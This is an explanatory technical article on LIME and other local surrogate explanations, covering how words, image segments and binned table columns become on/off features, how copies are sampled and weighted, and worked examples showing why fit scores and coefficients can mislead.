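# Local surrogate explanations of text, image and tabular classifiers: why the linear fit differs by data type

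## How a local surrogate explains one prediction

A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates a more complex model near a single input, so that people can see what drove the complex model's output for that input. The complex model is usually a classifier, such as a neural network that categorizes photographs or a collection of decision trees that sorts loan applications. Its workings may be secret or too complex to follow, so a surrogate method treats it as a black-box model. The method supplies inputs and records outputs without using any other information about the model.

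The best-known local surrogate method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Surrogates are older than LIME. Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees from trained neural networks in 1996. In *bLIMEy* (2019), Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that LIME's advance was in the features its surrogate uses. These are simple yes-or-no facts about the input, such as whether a given word is still in the text, and they can differ from the features the black-box model uses. They made the approach work for text and images as well as tabular data (rows with a fixed set of columns, such as age or income).

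The explanation describes the surrogate, and it describes the black-box model only to the extent that the two agree. This agreement, called fidelity, varies between predictions, and the reasons for poor fidelity differ between text, images and tables.

### Why accuracy was not enough

LIME was designed to help people decide whether to trust a model, such as a doctor deciding whether to act on a machine diagnosis or a developer deciding whether to deploy the model. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on held-out data, i.e. examples kept back from training. Ribeiro and colleagues showed how this accuracy can mislead, using a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting"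 occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. Ribeiro and colleagues then removed many of the features that do not generalise and trained a second classifier. It did worse on the newsgroup test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so a developer who looked only at test accuracy would have chosen the classifier that generalised worse.

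Another experiment used a deliberately faulty classifier. It was trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and it predicted "wolf" for any picture with snow or a light background at the bottom. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course looked at ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and twelve mentioned snow as a possible feature. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Because the students saw the same pictures twice and the fault was severe, the result is better evidence that an explanation can expose a severe fault than that its coefficients are accurate.

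The paper sets three requirements for explanations. They must be understandable to a person, work with any classifier, and be locally faithful, meaning that they match the model's behaviour near the input being explained. An explanation can be locally faithful without describing the whole model correctly. A feature that matters for most inputs may be irrelevant to a particular one, and vice versa.

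### From the input to the coefficients

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* works through the example of a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", to which a deep decision tree gives a spam probability of 0.99. The first step is to choose on/off features. Here, each feature is a 0/1 variable that records whether one of the comment's seven words is present (the smiley counts as a word), so the original comment is a row of seven ones. LIME then removes words at random to make altered copies, which together form the neighbourhood. One copy, "Christmas Song visit my ;)", has zeros for "For" and "channel!".

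Each copy then goes to the black-box model, and the surrogate has to reproduce the model's output. For the copy just quoted, the decision tree returns a spam probability of 0.17. People mostly apply LIME to classifiers, but Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) point out in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that the method is a regression on the probability of one class. A drop from 0.99 to 0.60 therefore affects the surrogate's fit even though the predicted label stays the same. Sokol and colleagues describe the alternative of training the surrogate as a classifier on the labels, but LIME does not do this.

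When a classifier has more than two classes, the user has to choose which one to explain, and LIME fits a separate surrogate for each. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a photograph that Google's Inception network assigned probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The explanation for each class highlights different parts of the picture. Most of the time needed to produce an explanation is spent querying the classifier. With 5,000 altered copies of the input, LIME explained a prediction of a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose outputs the model averages) in under three seconds on a laptop, but took about ten minutes to explain a prediction of the Inception network.

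LIME gives each copy a weight that falls as the copy becomes less like the original. A setting called the kernel width controls how quickly the weight falls. LIME then fits a linear model to the weighted copies, with the on/off features as inputs and the black-box probabilities as targets. It shows the user the model's coefficients, or only the largest ones, as the importance of each word. A positive coefficient means that the word's presence goes with a higher probability of the chosen class near the original text, and a negative coefficient means a lower probability.

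A linear surrogate rarely fits as well as it does in the spam example. Molnar lists five altered copies. The decision tree gives 0.99 to the two that contain "channel!" and 0.17 to the three that do not, regardless of which other words are missing. A surrogate with an intercept of 0.17, a coefficient of 0.82 on "channel!" and zeros elsewhere reproduces all five outputs.

### The objective and the regression used in practice

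Ribeiro and colleagues state the method as an optimisation problem. The explanation of an input $x$ is

$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \, \bigl\{ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \bigr\}$$

where $f$ is the black-box model, $g$ is a candidate surrogate from some family $G$ (for instance, all linear models), and $\pi_x$ expresses how close a copy is to $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces $f$ near $x$. The second term, $\Omega(g)$, measures how complicated $g$ is, for example by the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model. A surrogate with hundreds of terms might follow the black-box model more closely, but no one could make sense of it.

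For linear surrogates the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors,

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \,\bigl(f(x_i) - g(z_i)\bigr)^2$$

in which $x_i$ is the $i$-th altered copy in its original form (a text, say), $z_i$ is the same copy as a row of on/off features, and $\pi_i$ is its weight. The black-box model receives $x_i$ and the surrogate receives $z_i$. Much of what can go wrong with the fit comes from this difference, since two inputs that the black-box model distinguishes may look identical in the surrogate's features.

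In the 2016 paper, the complexity term $\Omega$ is infinite for any surrogate with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients, which limits the explanation to $K$ features. Finding the best $K$ features exactly is intractable, so the paper selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that drives the less useful coefficients to zero, and then estimates their weights by least squares. Molnar's *LIME* notes that the software in practice optimises only the loss, and the user sets the complexity in advance by choosing $K$. A smaller $K$ gives a shorter explanation but may reduce fidelity.

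The current software differs from the paper both in how it selects features and in how it fits the line. According to its documentation, the LIME package by default adds features one at a time if the user asks for six or fewer; if the user asks for more, it keeps those with the largest weights in a fit on all of them. Lasso remains available as an option. The package then fits the surrogate by ridge regression unless the user supplies another method. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large coefficients to the squared error:

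$$\hat{\beta} = \underset{\beta_0,\, \beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \;\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \,\bigl(y_i - \beta_0 - \beta^{\top} z_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

Here $y_i = f(x_i)$ is the black-box output for copy $i$, $\beta_0$ is the intercept, and the entries of $\beta$ are the coefficients that the user sees. The default is $\lambda = 1$. Mardaoui and Garreau argue that this penalty hardly matters for text. The first term grows with the number of copies, 5,000 by default, while the second grows with the number of distinct words, typically a few dozen, so one can set $\lambda$ to zero and still describe the method's behaviour well. The gap between the two terms is smaller for images, because the package makes only 1,000 copies by default.

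### What the fit score measures

Least squares returns a line even when no line describes the outputs well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the black-box model is highly non-linear even close to the input, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. They suggested estimating how faithful each explanation is on the neighbourhood and showing the estimate to the user.

The package returns such an estimate under the name "score". It is the weighted $R^2$ of the surrogate, or fit score:

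$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \pi_i \,\bigl(y_i - g(z_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i \,\bigl(y_i - \bar{y}\bigr)^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the weighted mean of the black-box outputs. The numerator is the weighted squared error that the surrogate leaves. The denominator is the total weighted variation of the outputs, which is also the error that one would make by predicting their mean every time. A score of 1 means that the line reproduces every output in the neighbourhood, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than the mean. In general $R^2$ can be negative, as the documentation of scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.Ridge* (the regression routine that LIME uses) warns, because a model can do worse than the mean on data that it was not fitted to. This cannot happen with LIME's default surrogate. TensorWatch's *def explain_instance_with_data()*, a copy of LIME's fitting code inside a Microsoft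 tool, shows that the program computes the score on the same copies, and with the same weights, that it used for the fit. No fresh copies serve as a test.

Along with the fit score, the program returns the surrogate's prediction for the original input. Subtracting this from the black-box output gives the error at that one point, whereas the fit score is based on errors over the whole neighbourhood. The two can differ considerably. The documentation of tidymodels' *lime*, a version of the package for the programming language R, includes a random forest that classifies iris flowers from four measurements, with surrogates limited to two of them. For each of five flowers, the forest gives the predicted species a probability of 1 and the surrogate predicts between 0.977 and 0.988, an error of about 0.02. But the fit scores are between 0.68 and 0.70, which means the surrogates leave almost a third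 of the variation in their neighbourhoods unexplained.

Conversely, a black-box model could follow a line on nearly all of the altered copies but depart from it at the original. The fit score would hardly change, because the original is only one row among thousands. To check whether the line passes through the prediction being explained, a user has to compare the surrogate's prediction for the original directly with the black-box model's.

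### A worked example: "not good"

A surrogate with a respectable fit score can still mislead, as a two-word text shows. Suppose a black-box model returns the probability that a text expresses positive sentiment, and the text is "not good". There are four possible copies. To keep the arithmetic simple, each has the same weight and there is no ridge penalty.

| Copy | "not" | "good" | Black-box output | Surrogate | Output minus surrogate |
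|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" (original) | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| "not" | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| "good" | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.15 |

With equal weights and all four combinations present, each least-squares coefficient is a difference between two averages. The outputs with "not" average 0.2 and those without it average 0.7, so the coefficient of "not" is −0.5. The outputs with "good" average 0.5 and those without it 0.4, which makes the coefficient of "good" +0.1. The intercept is 0.65, and the surrogate is

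$$g = 0.65 - 0.5 \cdot \text{not} + 0.1 \cdot \text{good}$$

The mean output is 0.45, and the squared deviations from it sum to 0.1225 + 0.0225 + 0.2025 + 0.0025 = 0.35. The surrogate misses each output by 0.15, so its total squared error is 4 × 0.0225 = 0.09. The fit score is 1 − 0.09/0.35, or about 0.74. At the original input, the surrogate predicts 0.25, while the model returns 0.1.

The user sees an explanation in which "not" counts strongly against a positive reading and "good" counts slightly in favour of one. The part about "good" is wrong for this text, because adding "good" after "not" lowers the output from 0.3 to 0.1. Adding "good" to an empty text raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9. The coefficient of +0.1 is the average of these two effects, −0.2 and +0.4, so it is correct only as a summary of the neighbourhood.

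An exact formula for this model needs a further term, which is active only when both words are present:

$$f = 0.5 - 0.2 \cdot \text{not} + 0.4 \cdot \text{good} - 0.6 \cdot \text{not} \cdot \text{good}$$

The last term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on whether another is present. A linear surrogate over single words has no term for this. Of the total variation of 0.35, "not" accounts for 0.25, "good" for 0.01, and the part of the interaction that the linear fit cannot capture for the remaining 0.09. More copies would not help, because the four in the table are the only ones possible. Nor can a reader tell from the score which coefficient is misleading. In a one-word explanation, the surrogate would keep "not" and drop "good". This would remove the misleading coefficient, but the score would still fall slightly, from 0.74 to 0.71.

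Omitting the ridge penalty makes little difference at realistic sample sizes. The default penalty would halve both coefficients with four copies, but it would shrink them by less than 0.1% with 5,000 copies spread evenly over the same four combinations.

The "not good" example also shows a limit of the main faithfulness test in the 2016 paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on two sets of product reviews so that no prediction depended on more than ten features. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of these features on average for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. This is good evidence that LIME can find the words that matter, but it does not test whether their weights, or even their signs, are right. The explanation of "not good" would score perfectly because it names both relevant words.

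### Text, images and tables

Interaction is one of two general obstacles described in the 2016 paper. The other is that the on/off features may be unable to express what the model responds to. In the paper's example, a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Because the tone covers the whole picture, the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain the label. How often either obstacle arises depends on the model and on the on/off features, which differ by data type.

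For text, the surrogate's features record which words remain. The fit depends on how often words alter one another's effect, as "not" and "good" do, and on how the classifier responds to the broken sentences left when words are removed. For images, the features record which segments (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) are visible and which are covered by a fill such as plain grey. The fit depends on whether the segments match the regions that influence the classifier and on how the classifier responds to grey patches. For tabular data, the features record whether each value falls in the same category or bin (a range of values) as the original. Many different rows then share one set of on/off values, so the fit depends on how much the black-box output varies inside a bin, because the surrogate cannot capture that variation.

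## Turning words, image segments and table columns into on/off features

After LIME randomly selects features to switch off, it must build a matching input for the black-box model to classify. This requires an encoding, a rule that links inputs to rows of zeros and ones. For text and images, a row of zeros and ones completely determines the input, but for tables under LIME's default settings, very many inputs can share the same zeros and ones.

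### Words

LIME gives each distinct word of a text one feature and deletes the word when the feature is 0. It stores the original word order, so each row of zeros and ones produces exactly one shortened text. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, point out that only text allows true removal, and that this is due more to the classifiers than to the encoding, because text classifiers accept inputs of any length. Replacing a word with an unknown token sometimes has the same effect as deleting it. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) shows this for classifiers that use TF-IDF, a form of word counting that gives rare words more weight. A token from outside the training vocabulary has no weight in TF-IDF, so the classifier treats the replacement as a deletion.

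The encoding ignores repetition and word order. All occurrences of a word share one feature, and LIME removes them together (*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, 2022). In "great cast but not a great film", the word "great" gets a single coefficient, although only one of its two occurrences follows "not". "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same features, even though the black-box model receives the remaining words in their original order and may respond to it. Sokol and Flach suggest using groups of neighbouring words as features, which would preserve some of the order.

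Words that are not in the text have no features. Mardaoui and Garreau note that LIME only deletes words, so every copy consists of words from the original. If a classifier gives a comment a low spam probability because the word "subscribe" is absent, the explanation cannot show this, because it has no coefficient for that word.

None of these omissions lowers the fit score. LIME never removes one "great" without the other and never reorders the words that remain, so no two copies differ only in a respect that the encoding ignores. Suppose the text is "great cast, slow plot" and the black-box model is a plain sum over word presence:

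$$f = 0.3 + 0.4 \cdot \text{great} + 0.1 \cdot \text{cast} - 0.2 \cdot \text{slow}$$

Ignoring slight shrinkage from the ridge penalty, a linear surrogate reproduces the output for every copy, with coefficients of 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and, for "plot", 0, and a fit score of 1. If the model instead added 0.2 for each occurrence of "great" and the text contained two, the surrogate would still fit exactly with a coefficient of 0.4 for "great". The reader could not tell how the 0.4 divides between the two occurrences.

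### Image segments

For an image, LIME first runs a segmentation algorithm, usually one called quick shift. The example picture in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) has 84 segments, each with its own feature. LIME cannot delete a segment, because an image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so it paints over the segment instead. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, describe how LIME prepares a complete replacement image in advance. By default, every segment of the replacement image has the mean colour of the original segment, but the user can choose a single colour for the whole image. LIME then assembles each copy from the two images. For a pixel $u$ in segment $k$,

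$$x_u = z_k\, \xi_u + (1 - z_k)\, \bar{\xi}_u$$

where $\xi$ is the original, $\bar{\xi}$ is the replacement image and $z_k$ is the segment's on/off feature. Once the segments and the replacement image are fixed, each row of zeros and ones produces one image and therefore one output.

A segment's coefficient measures the effect of showing the segment instead of its fill, and the fill may carry much of the same information. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) took a photograph that a neural network classified as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83% and hid all but one of its 11 segments. The probability was still 77% when the fill was the mean colour, but 9% when it was black. The 2024 version of the paper has slightly different figures (84%, 78% and 15%) and adds a third fill, a random colour for each segment, which gave 56%.

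The same photograph appears in Sokol and Flach's *LIMEtree* (2020), a paper on a related method. When only the segment with the largest LIME coefficient (0.4) was visible, the probability was 77%. Uncovering its neighbour, which had the next largest coefficient (0.3), raised the probability only to 81%, because the network could already recognise the dog from the mean colours.

Mean colours hide little for two reasons. First, a segment of nearly uniform colour, such as sky or blurred background, looks almost the same after the replacement. Small segments tend to be uniform, so an image of many mean-coloured segments resembles a mosaic of the original. Second, segment borders tend to follow the outlines of objects, which remain visible when neighbouring segments have different fills. If a segment is perfectly uniform, switching its feature off changes nothing, so two different rows of zeros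 and ones produce the same image. Each row still has a single output, so the fit does not suffer, but the copies provide no information about what the segment contributes.

Sokol and Flach tested how general this is on photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. They divided each photograph into 5 to 40 segments and hid an increasing number of them, using 100 random patterns at each step and eleven different rules for colouring the hidden segments. They then measured how much the probability of the original top class changed. Filling with the mean colour, the default, changed the probability least, and its gap from the other rules widened as the number of segments grew. The other rules, which included black, pink and random colours, had almost the same effect as one another. This is strong evidence against the default fill for the network they tested, although the experiment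 measured how well each fill hides information and did not test how well a linear surrogate then fits.

The classifier may associate a fixed fill colour with some class, as blue suggests sky or water. White performed about as well as black on average, but Sokol and Flach expect it to work poorly on the dog photograph, which has snow in the background. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports a trial of eight simple fills, including black, the mean colour of the whole image and colours taken from neighbouring segments. In a photograph of a band-aid, none of them led LIME to rank the band-aid as the most important segment. The paper attributes such failures to fills that resemble the original and to segments whose shape gives away their content. A single photograph cannot show how common these failures are.

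Sokol and Flach also question the wolf and husky experiment of Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a faulty classifier relied on snow. "Removing" a patch of snow means filling it with its mean colour, which is off-white, so the altered image still looks snowy. The objection is sound, but this error would make snow look less important than it was, and the students still identified snow from the explanations.

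### Table columns

Most classifiers need a value in every column of a table row, so LIME has to change a value rather than delete it. It divides the range of a numerical column into bins, by default four, each holding a quarter of the training data. The column's on/off feature is 1 if the value in an altered copy of the row falls in the same bin as the original value, and 0 otherwise.

Sokol and Flach use the sugar content of food to explain why values are binned. If a product contains 70 g of sugar per 100 g and a feature recorded only whether a copy also had exactly 70 g, 0 g and 100 g would both count as "absent". People are more likely to think of sugar content as high or low. With boundaries at 40 g and 80 g, the feature is 1 for every value from 40 g up to 80 g, but 0 g and 100 g are still both coded as 0.

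LIME also uses the same bins for every row it explains. Sokol and Flach compare this to segmenting one photograph and applying the same segments to unrelated ones. The bins depend only on how the training data are distributed, and the black-box model's output may change abruptly in the middle of a bin.

The encoding thus loses information twice, first when values in the same bin become identical and then when all the other bins become a single 0. Merging the other bins can cause problems even when the bins follow the black-box model perfectly. Sokol and Flach give an example with two columns where the bin boundaries follow the border between a red and a green class. The explained row is in the second of four cells across the top. The cell to its left is red and the two to its right are green, but all three of these cells have the same on/off features.

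### How much fit the encoding can cost

The damage to the fit score has an exact expression. Let $z$ be a copy's row of zeros and ones. The variation of the black-box output $f$ over the neighbourhood splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(f) = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f \mid z)\bigr]$$

The first part is variation between copies with different zeros and ones, and a surrogate can in principle reproduce it. The second is variation among copies with the same zeros and ones, which no surrogate on these features can reproduce, whether it is linear or not. The highest possible fit score is therefore

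$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f \mid z)\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

For text and images with a fixed replacement rule, each $z$ has one output, so the second part is zero and the ceiling is 1. A linear surrogate falls short of 1 only when the outputs are not linear in the on/off features, for instance because words interact. For binned columns, the ceiling can be far below 1 even when the black-box model is as simple as possible.

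For example, a model might have one input column, $x$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and output $f(x) = x$. The column is split into four equal bins, and all copies have the same weight. The surrogate has one on/off feature, so it can make only two predictions, one for copies in the explained value's bin and one for the rest. Least squares sets these to the mean outputs of the two groups, and the coefficient is the difference between the means.

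| Bin of the explained value | Mean output inside | Mean output outside | Coefficient | Fit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 | −0.50 | 0.5625 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.542 | −0.17 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.458 | +0.17 | 0.0625 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.875 | 0.375 | +0.50 | 0.5625 |

The total variance of the output is 1/12. A quarter of the copies are inside the bin and three quarters are outside, so the surrogate's predictions have a variance of $\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac34 \cdot \beta^2$, where $\beta$ is the coefficient. Dividing by 1/12 gives a fit score of $2.25\,\beta^2$, which is 0.5625 for an outer bin and 0.0625 for an inner one. A more flexible surrogate would not fit any better, because a function of a single 0/1 variable can take at most two values.

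Most of the loss in fit comes from merging the bins. A surrogate with a separate prediction for each of the four bins would score 0.9375, so the binning itself lowers the score by only 0.0625. Merging the three other bins lowers it by a further 0.375 when the explained value is in an outer bin and 0.875 when it is in an inner one. If the model is a weighted sum of several such columns and LIME draws them independently, the fit score is an average of the columns' separate scores, so ten columns with inner values would still give 0.0625.

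For a value between 0.25 and 0.5, the coefficient is negative although the output rises with $x$ everywhere. According to Sokol and colleagues, a coefficient for a binned column shows whether being inside the range raises or lowers the output compared with being outside it. Most values outside this range are higher, so being inside lowers the output. The coefficient of −0.17 is correct for that comparison, but a reader could wrongly take it to mean that a larger $x$ would reduce the output, and LIME's bar chart of coefficients does little to prevent this.

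Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, derived what the coefficients become when LIME makes many copies. If the kernel width is large enough for all copies to have about the same weight, the coefficient of column $j$ with $p$ bins approaches

$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x) \mid x_j \text{ in the explained bin}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

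In the example this is $\tfrac43 (0.375 - 0.5)$, or −0.17. For linear models, they show that the coefficient is the model's own slope times a factor that depends only on where the explained value's bin lies among the others, whatever the kernel width. They count this proportionality in LIME's favour, and LIME correctly gives a coefficient of zero to any column the model does not use. But the factor changes sign from one side of the range to the other and can be zero in the middle. With a ten-column linear model and explained values near the centre of each range, moving from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

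Their result also implies that all rows in the same bins receive the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. In the example, values of 0.26 and 0.49 both get a coefficient of −0.17, while 0.24, just across the boundary, gets −0.5. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest using more bins if the exact value matters. With ten bins instead of four, the surrogate's prediction at the explained value is off by at most 0.05 instead of 0.125. But the fit score for an outer bin drops from 0.5625 to 0.27, because nine bins are now coded as 0 instead of three.

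### Randomness, and what the coefficients depend on

Sokol and Flach object to the default encoding because it adds randomness to the explanation and lowers fidelity. The randomness arises because LIME has to turn each 0 or 1 back into an actual value. For a 0, it picks one of the other bins at random and draws a value within it; for a 1, it draws a value from the bin that contains the explained value. Earlier researchers had noticed an instability in LIME's explanations without finding its source, and Sokol and colleagues had already traced it to these draws. Text and image explanations also vary between runs because LIME chooses at random which features to switch off, but it makes no further random draws after that.

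Drawing more copies addresses only one of the two complaints. Garreau and von Luxburg's result implies that the coefficients settle down as the number of copies grows, so more copies make them less random. The ceiling on the fit score doesn't change, because it depends on the encoding and not on the sample size. Sokol and Flach propose drawing complete table rows first and encoding them afterwards, so that zeros don't have to be turned back into values. Rows with the same zeros and ones would still have different outputs, so the ceiling would remain below 1.

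Sokol and Flach also worked out what the coefficients of a least-squares surrogate depend on when it has two binned columns. Rearranged, their solution amounts to three equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
\beta_0 + a_1 \beta_1 + a_2 \beta_2 &= \bar{y} \\
\beta_0 + \beta_1 + r_1 \beta_2 &= \bar{y}_1 \\
\beta_0 + r_2 \beta_1 + \beta_2 &= \bar{y}_2
\end{aligned}$$

Here $a_1$ is the share of copies with column 1 on, and $a_2$ is the share with column 2 on. Among the copies with column 1 on, $r_1$ is the share that also have column 2 on. Among those with column 2 on, $r_2$ is the share that also have column 1 on. The right-hand sides are the black-box model's mean outputs over all copies, over those with column 1 on, and over those with column 2 on. The explanation depends on the model only through these three averages, so two models with very different boundaries can have the same explanation.

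Sokol and Flach compare bins that ignore the black-box model with bins that follow its boundary. By adding three rows to each of two cells, they make $r_1$ equal to 1/2 and $r_2$ equal to 1/3 for both sets of bins. If the average outputs also agree, a surrogate without an intercept has the same coefficients in both cases, even though the second set of bins is better. Someone could also deliberately change an explanation by adding rows to selected cells, without changing the black-box model.

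When the surrogate has an intercept, as LIME's does, copies with both columns off help to determine $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ because they are included in the average $\bar{y}$. This contradicts their claim that such copies affect only the intercept. In the one-column example, the copies outside the bin are one side of the comparison. Their practical advice does not depend on this claim. There is little reason to divide a column into more than three bins (below, around and above the explained value) because, for a given set of rows, only the two boundaries around that value decide which rows count as 1.

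### Categories and columns without bins

Categorical columns, such as type of employment contract, need no bins because LIME can compare the categories directly. If a column has only two categories, a 0 identifies the other category, so no information is lost. A table with only yes-or-no columns therefore has a one-to-one encoding, like a text, and its ceiling is 1.

When a column has three or more categories, the "off" value again merges several of them. Suppose a model outputs 0.2 for temporary contracts, 0.5 for fixed-term ones and 0.8 for permanent ones, and the three are equally common among the perturbed copies. For a fixed-term employee, the other two categories also average 0.5, so the coefficient and the fit score are both zero, even though the output depends only on the contract. The coefficient for a categorical column compares one category with a mixture of the rest, so it can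 change when the mixture does.

LIME also lets the user switch off binning for numerical columns, and the R package iml does not bin at all. The surrogate then receives the column's values on a standardised scale, and the coefficient becomes a slope, which is how much the predicted output changes when the value increases by one unit on that scale. Standardising makes the slope for income in dollars comparable with the slope for age in years. Without binning, the surrogate fits the model $f(x) = x$ exactly, with a positive slope wherever the explained value lies.

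Sokol and colleagues warn that using raw values instead of bins makes the surrogate less focused on the explained row, because the features are no longer defined by that row's own bin. Only the weights and the way LIME draws the copies then keep the explanation local, and LIME draws them using the spread of the whole training set.

Raw values suit models that change steadily, but bins are better for models that jump at the bin boundaries. For example, suppose a model returns 1 when $x$ is between 0.25 and 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For an explained value in that range, the binned surrogate fits perfectly, while a straight line through the same evenly spread values has a fit score of 0.0625. The binned surrogate had the same score for $f(x) = x$, because both scores equal the squared correlation between $x$ and membership of that bin.

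## Sampling and weighting the neighbourhood

The on/off features determine which copies of an input the surrogate can distinguish. Its coefficients also depend on which copies LIME draws and how it weights them, both of which differ between text, images and tables. For text, most of the weight falls on copies that keep more than half of the words. For images and tables, the default settings produce almost no copies close to the original, and weighting cannot replace the missing copies.

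### How LIME draws the copies

To make each perturbed copy of a text with $d$ distinct words, LIME picks a number from 1 to $d$ uniformly at random and deletes that many of the distinct words, also chosen at random, as Mardaoui and Garreau describe. With 100 distinct words, 10% of the copies lose ten words or fewer and 1% lose all of them. As a result, words tend to disappear together. In a long text, each word survives in about half of the copies, but among the copies that keep a given word, any other word survives in about two thirds.

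To make each perturbed copy of an image, LIME hides each segment independently with probability 1/2. With 100 segments, about 96% of the copies have between 40 and 60 hidden. The probability that a copy has ten or fewer hidden is about $10^{-17}$, and even among 1,000 copies, the one with the fewest hidden segments is typically still missing about a third of them.

For a table row, LIME picks a bin for each column independently and at random. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, it then draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges, with a mean and spread taken from the training data in that bin. With four bins, a value leaves its original bin three times out of four, so an average of 7.5 values change bins in a row with ten columns. The chance that every value stays in its original bin is $4^{-d}$ for $d$ columns, or about one in a million for ten. A neighbourhood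 of 5,000 copies will almost never contain such a row apart from the original.

Text can be sampled in ways other than LIME's. A text-explanation library from FOR-SIGHT-AI also fits a weighted linear model to altered copies of the text, but its documentation gives a default perturbation probability of 0.5. If the library applies this probability to each word separately, it samples a long text much as LIME samples an image, and its explanation may differ from LIME's for that reason alone.

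### How much the weights localise the fit

The formula for a copy's weight depends on the data type. For text, a copy that has lost a share $t$ of the distinct words gets the weight

$$\pi = \exp\left(\frac{-\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-t}\,\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. The expression $1-\sqrt{1-t}$ is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the copy's row of zeros and ones and the original's row of ones. It takes no account of which words are missing, so deleting "not" moves a copy exactly as far from the original as deleting "the".

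For tables with binned columns, the weight depends on the number $m$ of columns whose value has left its original bin:

$$\pi = \exp\left(\frac{-m}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width here as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, where $d$ is the number of columns, but the copy of LIME's Python code on Hugging Face documents it as $0.75\sqrt{d}$. For ten columns, these widths are 2.74 and 2.37. If $\nu$ is the width from the code, $2\nu^2$ equals $1.125d$, so the weight depends only on the share of columns that changed.

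| Share of features switched off | Weight in text | Weight in tables |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 75% | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.0003 | 0.41 |

A row in which every column has changed bins has 41% of the original row's weight, or 51% under Garreau and von Luxburg's formula. With ten columns, weighting lowers the average number of changed columns only from 7.5 to 7.3. The kernel also does not account for distances within or between bins.

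For images, *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* gives the kernel with the same distance and width as for text but without the 2 in the denominator. A half-hidden image then gets a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.50. With either formula, weighting has little effect because nearly all image copies are about equally far from the original. With 100 segments, it lowers the average number of hidden segments from 50 to 49.2 with the 2 and to 48.4 without it. In a long text, the text kernel lowers the average share of deleted words from 50% to about 30%, because text sampling produces many copies with few deletions and the kernel gives these more weight.

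### Flat responses in images

A segment's coefficient is informative only if the black-box output varies between copies. In their stratified-sampling paper, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues show that this variation can disappear as the number of segments grows. They took a photograph that a neural network classified as a hyena with a probability of 99.46% and divided it into 50, 100, 150 and 200 segments. For each division they ran LIME ten times with 1,000 copies, filling hidden segments with their mean colour. With 50 segments, the outputs varied enough for some segments to stand out. With more segments, the outputs moved closer together, and the coefficients became smaller and more alike.

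They measure the variation in the outputs by range coverage,

$$RC(Y) = \frac{Q_{99}(Y) - Q_{1}(Y)}{f(\xi)}$$

where $Y$ is the set of black-box outputs, $Q_{99}$ and $Q_1$ are its 99th and 1st percentiles, and $f(\xi)$ is the output for the original image. A value near 0 indicates a flat response. For the coefficients they use the coefficient of variation, $CV(\beta) = \sigma_\beta / \mu_\beta$, which is the standard deviation of the coefficients divided by their mean. A value near 0 means that all segments look about equally important.

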